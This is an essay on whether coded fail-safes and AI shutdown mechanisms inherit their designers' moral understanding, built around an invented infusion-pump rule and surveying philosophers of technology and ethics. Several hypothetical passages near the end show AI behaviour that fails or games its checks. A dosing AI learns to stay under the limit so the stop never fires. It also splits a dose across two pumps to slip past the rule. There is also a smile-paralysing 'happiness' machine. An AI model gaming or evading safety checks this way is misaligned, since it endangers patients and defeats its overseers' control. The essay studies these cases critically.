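# Do human-coded fail-safes inherit their designers' moral understanding? The question and its consequences for AI shutdown mechanisms

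## What a fail-safe is and where moral judgement enters it

A fail-safe is a part of a system that puts the system into a less harmful condition when something goes wrong, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a pipeline climbs too high. A shutdown mechanism is a fail-safe that halts an AI system, whether code, a person or the system itself triggers it. Many of the designers' reasons for building fail-safes are moral, since they do not want anybody hurt. How far a shutdown mechanism deserves trust depends partly on whether it inherits any of their moral understanding. Moral understanding means a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, which lets its holder judge new cases and give reasons.

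The engineering definitions leave people to judge what counts as safe. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure" and notes that the safe conditions need to be defined for each application.

### Trigger, safe state and override

The designers of a fail-safe choose a trigger, the measurable condition that sets it off. They also choose a safe state, the condition it puts the system into, which they judge to be harmless enough. Finally, they decide who may stop the system and who has an override, the power to cancel or prevent a stop. *CP-12 Safe Mode*, a template security control for critical systems such as nuclear plants and air traffic control, leaves blanks for the trigger and the safe state. Each organisation fills in its own conditions for entering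 safe mode and its own restrictions once there.

A fail-safe's trigger has to be something a machine can measure, and most of what designers care about isn't. They fear a fire that kills people, for example, but the detector registers light or heat. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides on industrial safety systems, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, mention that reflected sunlight or a welder's flame can set off a fire detector. In the welder's case, the flame is real and the detector is working correctly, but nobody wanted the plant to stop.

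Choosing a safe state means ranking goods against each other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *fail safe* as a way of ending system functions that protects data, property and life, though security may suffer. It defines *fail secure* as a way of ending them that keeps the system secure, though damage may follow. When the power fails, a door with an electric lock must either unlock or stay locked. If it unlocks, people can escape a fire, but thieves can also enter.

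Switching a system off is not always harmless. *Safe State*, an entry in the drilling trade body IADC's Lexicon that reproduces wording from an international technical report, notes that some states are safer than others, that some stay safe only under continuous control, and that a state that is safe for one purpose may raise the risk of a different accident. An aircraft, for example, cannot safely switch off in flight. Designers therefore sometimes choose a "safe fall-back state" (Electropedia, 2017), in which the system keeps running with reduced functions.

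Hospital infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a vein at a set rate, show why it matters whether a user can override a fail-safe. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, distinguish hard limits, which the clinician cannot override, from soft limits, which the clinician can dismiss after a warning. A hard limit puts the designers' judgement above the nurse's, while a soft limit leaves the final decision to the nurse, who can see the patient but may be tired and wrong.

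### False stops and missed stops

A false stop is one the designers would not have wanted had they seen the case, and a missed stop is one they would have wanted but that did not happen. Lundteigen and Rausand similarly distinguish a safety system's failure to act on demand from its acting without a demand. But their "demand" is a condition listed in the specification, whereas false and missed stops depend on what the designers would have judged. A mechanism can therefore match its specification on every test and still produce false or missed stops. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* describes P7009, a standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, as verifying that the fail-safe works for the faults in the "intended fault model". This verification does not cover anything the designers left out of the model.

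Designing a shutdown system to avoid missed stops tends to cause more needless ones, and vice versa. Suppose a plant has N identical sensors and shuts down when at least M of them signal danger. On Lundteigen and Rausand's analysis, it will still shut down when needed if up to N − M sensors are dead, and will keep running if up to M − 1 misfire. With three sensors and M = 1, the plant stays protected with two dead sensors, but a single misfire stops it. If each sensor misfires at a rate λ, needless stops occur at a rate of 3λ (Ye, 2020, *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*). With M = 3, the plant keeps running if two sensors misfire, but one dead sensor is enough to cause a missed stop. M = 2 tolerates one fault of each kind. The formulas don't determine which M to use. That depends on how many needless stops the designers would accept to avoid one missed stop, which is a question about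 how bad the harms are.

Industrial standards tend to favour stopping. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems that Ye quotes, classes a fault that causes a needless shutdown as a "safe failure". But the engineering textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* grants that there is nothing safe about a needless shutdown, and Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that goes off by mistake while somebody is driving. The definition in IADC Lexicon's *Safe Failure* seems better because it calls a failure safe only with regard to a given safety function. Needless shutdowns can also cause necessary ones to be missed. Ye warns that when a mechanism stops too often, its operators lose trust in it and may bypass it, sometimes permanently.

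### Code, switches and trained dispositions

The shutdown mechanism in an AI system can be a rule written in code, a switch that a person operates, or a disposition that developers train into a model. A system may combine these, but moral judgement enters each at a different place.

Engineers who code a stop condition must judge beforehand, from imagined cases, when it should trigger. With a manual switch, an operator who can see the actual case makes the judgement, although the designers still decide who the operator is and what information that person gets. The switch itself needs no moral understanding because it only carries a command. It is harder to say where judgement enters a trained disposition to halt. Developers train a model on examples in which halting is the right response, and the model acquires a tendency to halt, but nobody has written down a condition that determines when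 it will. The developers have to test how the tendency carries over to cases unlike the examples.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, offered a scheme that helps place fail-safes. The first kind, ethical impact agents, are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, typically for safety or security. Moor's examples, which he credits with "designed reflexes", are aircraft systems that warn pilots of the ground or of another plane on a collision path, and cash machines that check the account and pay out the right sum.

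An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what should be done, even when principles conflict. Moor imagined a robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane, and in 2009 he thought sophisticated machines of this kind were still some way off. Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something) as well. His main example is normal adult humans.

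Moor distinguishes explicit ethical agents, which act from ethical principles, from implicit ones, which merely act according to them. A cash machine that pays out the right sum acts according to honesty, while a bank clerk who recounts the notes because it would be wrong to short-change a customer acts from honesty, though the customer gets the same money either way.

A coded fail-safe is a standard case of the implicit ethical agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, describes such agents as acting automatically "for fixed situations" and adds that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be one of degree. A fail-safe with a fixed trigger can go wrong when the situation changes, even if nobody has changed the code. Moor describes a similar failure in a program he classes as an impact agent. It stores years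 as two digits, so its date comparisons are correct through 1999 and wrong from 2000 on.

*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) defines an implicit agent as one that lacks the ability to violate what people expect of it. It has no understanding of good or bad, and its makers can guarantee its behaviour. For example, a robot floor cleaner working near a toddler and some stairs is implicitly ethical if engineers can list what the environment may do and every computation that may follow, and so prove to users that the robot never pushes the toddler down the stairs. This guarantee is a reason to aim for implicit agents, although Moor thought that aiming only for them was settling for too little. An agent is explicit if a theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any other known theory, and if nobody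 can guarantee that it will always choose one of those actions.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues do not discuss language models, but their test gives an awkward result for a model trained to stop. If nobody can supply the proof, the model is not an implicit agent. It is an explicit agent only if some account of its ethics predicts what it will do. If no account does, it is neither. Training may therefore lose the guarantee without gaining understanding. A coded stop can keep the guarantee, because its makers can promise that the rule will fire when its condition holds, but this does not help if the condition is wrong for the case.

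### Three meanings of "inherit"

A fail-safe might inherit its designers' moral understanding in three senses. It might carry their values, in that they built it for the sake of safety and it serves safety because of how they built it (philosophers call such a value "embodied"). It might agree with their judgement, stopping when they would say it should and not otherwise, in which case every false stop and missed stop counts against that agreement. Or it might grasp their reasons, and only this amounts to moral understanding.

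A mechanism can have one of these without another. A pump's motor might have a cut-out against overheating, and might happen to overheat at exactly the rates that would endanger a patient. The cut-out would then stop the pump when a careful doctor would, even though nobody built any concern for patients into it. Understanding the reasons for a limit doesn't guarantee agreement either, since a nurse may see exactly why the limit exists and still disagree with its designers about a particular patient. With coded rules, the more likely problem is that a mechanism carries a value but gets cases wrong.

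### An invented example: the infusion pump

The following example is invented, including the medical details. An AI system reads a patient's chart and sets the rate at which a pump delivers a painkiller. A separate coded rule checks the rate r, in milligrams an hour. The entire rule is "if r > 10, stop the pump." Nobody at the bedside can override it.

A nurse types a patient's weight as 700 kilograms instead of 70, so the AI system sets the pump to 60 mg an hour instead of 6. The rule stops the pump, as its designers intended. Another patient, who is dying, needs 14 mg an hour to be free of pain, and the rule stops that pump too. This false stop is cruel because the safe state is no painkiller. A third patient gets 6 mg an hour, a normal dose, together with another drug that makes it dangerous. This is a missed stop, because the rate is below 10 mg an hour and the pump keeps running.

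The designers knew that too much of the drug can kill and that typing errors often produce large numbers. They also knew that the pump exists to relieve pain, that a dying patient may reasonably accept a risk that someone recovering from surgery should not, and that the danger of a dose depends on what else the patient is taking. They could have given any of this as a reason, but they coded only the concern about overdose, as the number 10. The rule cannot account for pain relief, the patient's wishes or other drugs because its only input is the rate.

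Even the worry about overdose does not appear in the code as a reason. A firm that cared only about avoiding lawsuits or saving money on the drug might write the same line, and its program would behave identically for every patient. The pump may well carry its designers' concern for safety, if a made thing can carry a value at all, but it understands nothing. Its behaviour matches their judgement for one patient out of three, although it has worked as specified every time.

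The designers could change the safe state so that the pump drops to 10 mg an hour instead of zero. The dying patient would then be in less pain, but the patient with the mistyped weight would get 10 mg when 6 was right. They could also add an override, which would let a nurse restore the 14 mg but also approve the 60 mg. Neither change helps the third patient, because the pump raises no alarm and nobody has reason to check.

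Real pump limits work in much the same way. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, set limits for four drugs in a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. They put each limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which left prescribers room to round. An exceptional case may call for more than the usual maximum, and a fixed number can't account for that, so they made every limit soft and left the judgement to the person at the pump. Then they programmed test pumps for two imaginary babies. None of the 32 usual doses set off an alert, and all 32 tenfold errors did. Twofold and fivefold errors sometimes got through, because a low dose can be doubled and still be under the limit. When the researchers gave one drug the rate meant for another, the pumps raised an alert in only 24 of 98 cases, because in the other 74 the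 wrong rate was within the permitted range.

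## Can a made thing carry its makers' values?

In the least demanding sense of "inherit", a fail-safe carries its designers' values. Philosophers of technology have long argued over whether any made thing can do this, mostly using bridges, knives and guns as examples. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, hold that a made thing can embody a value if its designers made it for the sake of that value, using it in suitable circumstances serves the value, and it does so because they designed it to.

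A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build it to protect people from floods, and its design does protect them. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that disvalue because nobody designed it for killing. Van de Poel later added the case of a badly designed pacemaker, which does not embody well-being because it fails to do patients the good its makers intended.

The invented infusion pump rule, which stops the pump when the rate passes 10 mg an hour, qualifies, as the dike does. Its designers chose that limit to protect patients from overdoses, which is why it catches the mistyped weight. The motor's cut-out does not qualify because it stops the pump at dangerous rates only by coincidence.

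How much of a value the rule embodies depends on how the value is described. The dike embodies safety against flooding, even though it is useless against fire. The pump rule likewise embodies safety against high rates. It is less clear that it embodies patient safety, since a patient on a normal dose and a dangerous second drug comes to harm while the rule works as written. Nearly every working fail-safe embodies its value if that value is described narrowly enough to match the trigger, but the pump rule's designers cared about high rates only because they can kill patients.

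### Intended, embodied and realised value

In 2020 van de Poel argued that neither what designers wanted nor what happens in use is enough to determine a thing's values. He distinguished intended value, which designers aim at, from realised value, which results from actual use. Embodied value is what designers intended and what proper use brings about. Good intentions don't make a bad pacemaker good, and one fatal crash doesn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since freak conditions or misuse may have caused it. In both cases the reason for praise or blame lies outside the thing. Van de Poel compares this to a promise. If I promise to give you an object, I have a reason to guard it from thieves, but that reason comes from my promise and not from the object itself.

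A lot depends on what counts as proper use. If the pump's manual says it is for patients recovering from surgery, a ward that connects a dying patient to it is using it improperly, and his pain does not count against the value embodied in the rule. If the manual also covers palliative care, the same pain results from proper use. Van de Poel accepts that two physically identical things can embody different values if their makers communicate different plans for using them. This is slightly uncomfortable, because a manufacturer could improve what its pump embodies by narrowing the uses listed in the manual.

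The distinction does help people decide what to fix. If the design embodies what its designers intended and things still go wrong, changing how people use it may be enough, for example by keeping dying patients off this pump. For the patient on two drugs, the pump needs a new design, because the designers meant to prevent deaths from the painkiller and their rule cannot prevent this one. Sometimes the designers' intentions were too narrow. They wrote the overdose rule without pain relief in mind, and after enough dying patients have suffered, they ought to add it to their aims.

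Van de Poel is less convincing about harm that nobody intended. A recommender system may steadily produce echo chambers even though its designers only wanted to serve customers. He holds that designers who find such harm recurring acquire a duty to redesign the system, and that meanwhile it fails to embody truth but doesn't embody untruth. So the pump rule would embody a lack of concern for the comfort of the dying, but not cruelty towards them. Van de Poel wants this result because it means the bread knife doesn't embody a negative value. But a bread knife kills when somebody misuses it, while the pump could repeatedly withhold pain relief in ordinary use, so it seems odd to excuse both on the same grounds.

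### How a system can lose a value

Unlike a dike, some AI systems rewrite themselves. Van de Poel (2023) warns in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that such a system can "disembody" a value by adapting itself so that it no longer serves that value under normal circumstances.

The pump rule cannot lose its value this way because it does not adapt, but the AI system that sets the rates might. In the invented example, suppose that this system keeps learning after installation and that its developers count every stop as an error. It learns never to set more than 10 mg an hour. The next time a nurse types 700 kilograms instead of 70, it sets the pump to 10 rather than 60. The rule, which has not changed, does not trigger. The right rate was 6, so the patient gets an overdose, whereas the same typing error would previously have stopped the pump.

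Van de Poel defines a whole system as embodying a value if it serves that value because of the components that people designed for it. The rule may therefore keep its value while the larger system of pump, software and staff loses it. A disposition to halt that developers have trained into a model is even more vulnerable, because later training for another purpose could weaken it without the loss being visible in any line of code.

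Van de Poel's remedy is to set some constraints that a system cannot change as it adapts. He calls the values behind them meta-values, because they govern how the system may change, and suggests that they include transparency and reversibility. For reversibility, developers could have the system store earlier versions of itself so that people can restore one. He excludes harm and fairness, since what counts as harm varies with context and may change over time.

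A shutdown mechanism can involve both kinds of value. The principle that people should always be able to stop the system and restore an earlier version is close to a meta-value. Deciding that 10 mg an hour is too much is a judgement about harm, and by van de Poel's reasoning it should stay open to revision. The pump's designers fixed the number and gave the nurse no way to intervene, which is nearly the opposite of what he recommends.

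He does not object to fixed safeguards as such. Some chain saws run only while the user presses both the rear handle and a lock-out switch above it, which makes it much harder to saw off a hand by accident. He thinks the gain in safety is worth the loss of freedom. But he warns against trying to make AI systems completely fail-safe, because designers who prevent all human intervention leave no way to correct a system that has drifted.

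### Pitt's neutrality thesis

All of this assumes that things can have values. According to the neutrality thesis they can't, and only what people do with them is good or bad. Philosophers rarely defend the thesis explicitly, and Heyndels names Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech as a clear exception. Pitt's argument appears in Kroes and Verbeek's 2014 volume *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, which also contains the definition above. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates what they do. He concedes that this definition already means people have values and artefacts don't, but he doesn't think that is a bad result.

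Pitt asks his opponents to show him where the value is. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that Robert Moses, a New York parks commissioner, wanted low overpasses on a Long Island highway so that buses could not carry inner-city residents to the beaches. Other scholars dispute the history. Pitt imagines somebody pointing to the height of an overpass in the drawings, where he sees a number, much like the one for the depth of the roadbed.

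He also asks whose value an artefact is supposed to carry. His university's football stadium might stand for the president's wish for prestige or for a player's hope of turning professional. So many people make so many decisions about any artefact that calling it value-laden tells us almost nothing.

Both questions are hard to answer for the pump rule. The 10 in "r > 10" looks like any other constant in the software, such as the number of seconds between readings. It may also have been chosen at a meeting where a pharmacologist wanted to reduce deaths and a lawyer wanted to reduce lawsuits.

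Pitt suspects that people who find values in machines want to escape responsibility. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, he blames the owner who skipped the inspection, or whoever made or checked the brakes, but never the brakes. He is right about that, and "the system stopped it" would not be an adequate answer to the family of a patient left in pain. But this doesn't show that machines are value-neutral, because designers who put a value into a rule are responsible for putting it there.

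In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) answer the question of where the value is by saying that hardly anybody who calls a technology value-laden means it literally. They take the term to mean that the technology's design alone gives good reason to expect effects in line with a value. A pharmacist who reads the pump's one-line rule, for example, can predict fewer tenfold overdoses before anyone connects a patient. This seems a good enough answer. A bridge is literally strong, even though the only way to point to its strength in the drawings is to point to numbers and materials.

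### Does a stop rule choose anything?

Swoboda and Lauwaert also reply to Pitt using his own idea of a value, on which having values means preferring some states of affairs and acting to bring them about. Artificial agents, unlike bridges, pursue goals and select among options. Swoboda and Lauwaert imagine a customer who cannot afford a book and could slip it into a bag unseen. In that position, an agent with a built-in model of honesty would rank putting the book back above smuggling it out, and act accordingly. They conclude that if the model reliably steers the agent's choices, the agent itself embodies the value, and they cite tests in text-based games as support.

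Swoboda and Lauwaert deny that honesty is embedded even in a cash machine, Moor's example of a machine with ethics built into its design. The machine pays out the right sum because it follows instructions, and it has no representation of any moral concept. The pump rule has none either, so by their reasoning it does not carry its makers' values. But this reasoning is hard to reconcile with their other reply. A cash machine's design gives excellent reason to expect honest payouts, so by the standard in that reply it ought to count as value-laden.

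It is also hard to say what the rule is missing. It only compares a rate with a limit and ranks nothing, but a programmer could make it rank options without changing what the pump does. Suppose running the pump scores 10 − r, where r is the rate in mg an hour, stopping it scores 0, and the program picks the higher score, with ties going to running. At 60 mg an hour, running scores −50 and the pump stops. At 6 it scores 4 and the pump runs. At 14 it scores −4, so the pump stops and the dying patient is in pain, as before. The new program behaves exactly like the old one at every rate. If ranking options were enough to embody a value, a few minutes of rewriting would have given the pump one.

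So the moral representation has to make the difference. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe one method, an "artificial conscience", which is a language model fine-tuned on people's moral judgements. It gives each available action an immorality score, and the agent is less likely to choose actions with higher scores. The score is also a number, but it depends on what the action is, whereas 10 − r depends only on the rate. An artificial conscience can therefore take more of a situation into account, but this doesn't seem to affect whether it carries a value, since a dike takes nothing into account and still protects people as its builders intended.

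### Affordances and delegated tasks

The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects neutrality, but he doesn't think an object's embodied value should depend on its designers' intentions. Intentions are hard to discover from the finished product, since a designer may choose wood because it is cheap or because it is pleasant to touch. Design documents help, but if another firm copies the product for its own reasons, two physically identical things would embody different values. The pump rule has this problem because, on Kroes and van de Poel's definition, the pumps of a firm that feared only lawsuits would embody no concern for patients, even though they ran the same line of code as the pumps of a firm that cared about them.

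Klenk instead uses affordances, a psychological term for what a thing enables somebody to do. A chair affords sitting to a person of the right height. An artefact embodies a positive value if it gives some people, in some conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. On this account, an assault rifle embodies a negative value whether or not anybody fires it, because it makes killing easy. A spoon can also be used to kill, but with much more difficulty, so Klenk considers how many people could do the thing, how likely they would be to succeed, and how normal the circumstances are.

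On this account the two firms' pumps have the same value, which seems right. The value also depends on the ward. In a surgical ward, the rule lets a nurse set a rate without fearing that a slip of the finger will kill someone. In a hospice, where more patients may need 14 mg, it often prevents staff from relieving pain. The account fits fail-safes imperfectly, though, because they often work by taking abilities away, or when nobody is trying to do anything. A relief valve may open at night in an empty plant, and it is a stretch to say that this gives people the ability to run the plant safely.

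In a 1992 essay, the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour described the mechanical door closer as a case of delegation, in which people hand a human task to a machine. When people forget to shut a door, somebody can nag them, hire a porter or fit a closer. He wrote similarly about a car with a light and an alarm to make him fasten his seat belt, and he saw no reason to look for morality only in the driver. Kroes and Verbeek say he views humans and artefacts as "ontological equals" in a network.

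The pump rule does a job that a second nurse might have done, checking the rate before the infusion starts. But designers can delegate only the part of the job they can specify. A second nurse who saw 60 mg would ask about the weight, and one who saw 14 mg would ask about the patient. The rule performs the check but leaves out these questions. Latour noticed a similar problem with door closers, since a stiff one keeps out people too small or frail to push the door open.

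His equal treatment of people and machines is harder to accept for fail-safes. An employer can explain to a porter why he should hold the door for a man on crutches, and can blame him if he doesn't, but can't do either with a door spring.

### Values that people attribute

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject the idea that designers insert values into artefacts. Values are things that people consider important, and people keep reinterpreting them. Technology and society shape each other, a process scholars call co-production. People attribute values to a machine because of what it does among them.

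One of Johnson and Verdicchio's cases is a gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs that a social network showed to fewer women than men. Advertisers bid more to reach young women, so the job advertisement lost the auction for their attention more often. They conclude that the bias came from the combination of the code and the advertisers' behaviour.

Their strongest objection to van de Poel uses Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, whose designers meant it to protect Israeli lives. If Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through, has the system lost that value even though nobody changed the code? Van de Poel could answer that only the realised value has fallen, and that the system still embodies protection as long as it protects people in normal circumstances. But if the new tactic becomes routine, normal circumstances have changed, and the embodied value is lost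 too. The pump rule would lose its embodied value in the same way if the hospital switched to a painkiller ten times as strong. The unchanged software would still allow a rate of 10 mg an hour, which could now kill.

This is a good reason to distrust the word "embedded", which suggests that a value stays where designers put it. But it doesn't follow that values are arbitrary. Johnson and Verdicchio grant that people have reasons for attributing values to artefacts, including the artefacts' own characteristics. They could agree with van de Poel and Klenk about everything the pump does to patients and still disagree about what to call it.

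### Safety without knowledge

The choice of account matters more to someone who has to inspect a fail-safe. Under Kroes and van de Poel's definition, the inspector needs the design documents as well as the test results. Under Klenk's, the documents matter less than what staff on the ward can and can't do with the pump. Latour's account adds the question of whose job the rule took over and which parts of that job nobody does any more. Johnson and Verdicchio give the inspector a reason to talk to patients' families and find out whether the drug has changed. Pitt would presumably want to know who approved the number. A careful inspector would do all of these things regardless of which account is right.

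None of this depends on whether the pump knows anything. A dike's height reflects what engineers knew about storms, but the dike holds back the sea without that knowledge. Kroes and van de Poel's conditions concern what designers intended and what happens when people use the result, so a thing can meet both without representing danger, people or harm. Swoboda and Lauwaert do require a representation of morality, but they don't claim that their agents are equal to humans, with consciousness and beliefs.

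Somebody still has to know why the limit is 10. Suppose the pump's designers retire, and a new engineer, tired of complaints about needless stops, raises the limit to 100 because that is the most the motor can deliver. She could not have learned what the 10 was for from the line "if r > 10, stop the pump". The next time someone mistypes a weight and sets the pump to 60 mg an hour, it will keep running because 60 is below the new limit.

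## Can a coded rule hold moral understanding?

The engineer who raised the pump's limit to 100 would probably have left it alone if the designers had put a comment beside the line, such as "higher rates can stop a patient's breathing". The comment would not have changed how the pump behaved, because a compiler discards comments before the program runs. The designers' reason would have reached the engineer but not the pump. Whether any machine could grasp that reason depends on what grasping a moral reason requires.

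### Hills's six abilities

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Take a moral claim p, such as "it is right to stop this infusion", and the reason q that makes it true, such as "at this rate the drug will probably kill her". To understand why p, a person has to believe p, believe that q is the reason, and be able, in suitable circumstances, to:

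1. follow somebody else's explanation of why p is true
2. explain it in her own words
3. work out p, or that p is likely, from q
4. work out a similar claim, p′, from a similar reason, q′
5. give q as the explanation of p
6. give q′ as the explanation of p′

Understanding takes more than knowing the reason. An engineer who reads the comment and trusts it knows why the limit is there. But if the hospital switches to a stronger drug and she sees no need to change the limit of 10, she hasn't understood the reason. Hills likens understanding to know-how, which people develop through practice and can rarely get by being told. So "inherit" is a slightly strained word even between people, because designers can give a successor their rule and their reason, but she has to develop the abilities herself.

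Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but Hills denies that his action has moral worth, because the reasons that make it right play no part in his choice. Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks that acting on moral advice can have moral worth, much as a patient has a good reason to take a medicine on her doctor's word.

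Hills accepts that some people should do as they are told. She quotes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. He spots blatant cases but misses many others, so he would do well to trust the women who tell him that a man is sexist. The pump rule is a bit like Peter, since it catches the blatant error but misses the dangerous combination of drugs. Unlike the rule, though, Peter can learn that his judgement is poor and ask somebody.

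### Testing the pump rule

The rule comes closest to the third ability, which is using the reason for a stop to work out that the stop is right. It stops the pump when the rate is 60. But it receives only the number, not the reason, so it would also stop the pump if the tube had come loose and the painkiller were dripping onto the floor.

The fourth ability is handling similar cases. The rule generalises to some extent, because it handles rates that nobody tried during testing, such as 37.2. But it generalises only across rates, so it fails when the painkiller is stronger.

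The other four abilities involve explanations. A programmer could have the pump display "Stopped because this rate could be fatal", which looks like the fifth ability. The message is correct for the patient with the mistyped weight. But the pump would display the same message for the dying patient, and in his case it doesn't explain why stopping is right, because stopping is wrong. The pump also can't follow an explanation from the nurse.

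Some philosophers think Hills requires too much ability to explain moral judgments. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. People sometimes know that something is wrong but can't say why. A machine that can't explain its judgments might meet Sliwa's standard more easily than Hills's, but the pump rule doesn't meet it, since it doesn't distinguish rescuing one patient from abandoning another.

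The pump also lacks the concepts. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that having a concept may require being able to recombine it with others. Somebody who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute. The pump can compare a rate with 10, but it can't apply "too high" to a patient's pain or the price of the drug.

### The codifiability argument

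The designers could write a longer rule that takes in weight, other drugs, prognosis and the patient's wishes. Codifiability is the claim that what morality requires can be written down as rules that settle every case. If the claim is false, no amount of extra code will reproduce the judgement of a good nurse. As an argument against machines, it runs roughly like this:

1. A coded machine decides what to do by applying rules that people wrote beforehand.
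2. No set of rules that people could write settles every case as good moral judgement would.
3. So a coded machine will get some cases wrong that good moral judgement would get right.
4. Moral understanding includes the ability to see, in such cases, that the rule has gone wrong.
5. A machine that has only the rules cannot see this, so it lacks moral understanding.

Most of the dispute is about the second step, which John McDowell defended in his 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason*. If a decent person tries to write down everything she thinks morality requires, McDowell expects her to keep finding cases in which applying her rules mechanically strikes her as wrong. He thinks this happens because no formula could capture her view, not because she has changed her mind. The designers would react to the dying patient in much the same way, since they never wanted him to suffer and find that their rule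 makes him suffer.

Jonathan Dancy gives a reason to expect such cases. He holds that a feature that favours an act in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but not if I learn that you stole it from the library. Similarly, a high rate is a strong reason to stop the pump of a patient recovering from surgery, but it may be no reason to stop the pump of a dying patient who needs that rate and accepts the risk.

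This doesn't establish the second step. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in 2005 that rules can allow for reasons that vary. A programmer could write a rule that treats a high rate as a reason to stop unless the patient is dying and has agreed to it. Dancy's observation rules out codes only if the list of exceptions never ends. An endless list is plausible for the whole of morality, but less so for a lift that must not move while its doors are open.

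In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the argument to oppose autonomous weapons. Soldiers have to make moral judgements about whom to kill, and if nobody can codify such judgement, nobody can program a weapon to exercise it. The argument suits the battlefield because so many unforeseen cases arise there.

The argument is harder to apply to a fail-safe, because its designers can choose a narrow task and leave the remaining cases to people. It does show that designers shouldn't expect a coded rule to agree with them in every case. It is less useful for showing that the rule understands nothing, which would be true even if the argument's second step were false. Suppose the designers had a table listing the correct decision for every possible patient, and the pump looked up the answer. The pump would never stop wrongly or fail to stop when it should, so it would always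 agree with the designers, but it still couldn't follow or give an explanation.

### A rule's words and its purpose

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that every general term has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where somebody has to decide whether the term applies. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters even where its words seem clear. He asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from putting a military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

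Code removes the penumbra, the borderline cases where people can disagree about whether a rule applies. Nobody can dispute that 10.1 is greater than 10, and engineers have good reason to value that certainty. But code does not solve the problem illustrated by Fuller's truck, where a case falls under a rule's wording but outside its purpose. The dying patient is plainly above the limit, yet the purpose of the limit gives no reason to stop his pump. A park keeper who sees an ambulance at the gate can consider the ban's purpose and let it in, whereas a coded barrier lets it in only if somebody thought of ambulances beforehand.

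Hart also argued that because lawmakers cannot foresee every case, their aims are partly unsettled too. This creates trouble for the idea that a rule inherits its makers' judgement. The lawmakers wanted a quiet park, but they had not decided how much quiet to give up for children's pleasure before somebody turned up with an electric toy car. The pump's designers may likewise never have considered how much risk a dying patient should be free to take. If so, they had made no judgement on that question that the rule could inherit, and asking what they "would have wanted" means asking them to make a new decision.

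A set of rules can also leave out its purpose. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, give the example of the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The rules allowed it, but it was dangerous and dull, so the game's authorities banned it. People had designed the game to encourage skill and flair, but the rules did not mention either.

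A machine that searches for ways to reach a goal can find a loophole like the flying wedge. Suppose the AI system setting the infusion rates aims to relieve pain and the ward has a second pump. It could run both at 9 mg an hour. Neither pump would stop, because neither exceeds 10, and the patient would receive 18. The designers would object at once, but the AI system cannot infer from the line of code what they would object to.

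### Rule-following

A clearer rule probably would not solve this. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two. The pupil does well until he reaches 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. The teacher could give him another rule for interpreting "add two", but he could misunderstand that as well, because no rule can settle by itself how it should be applied.

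Badea and Artus apply this to coded moral rules. An instruction to increase happiness doesn't specify what counts as happiness, and they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a machine that makes people "happy" by paralysing their faces into smiles. A definition of happiness would need interpreting too. They conclude that people interpret moral rules using values that lie outside the rules and can't be written down as further rules. They add that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world.

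Their argument applies better to inventive machines than to simple ones. They say the problem arises for any machine that can both affect the world and innovate, but the pump rule does not innovate. It compares two numbers and cannot reinterpret "greater than". Still, the question of what counts as following the rule arises again when the pump malfunctions.

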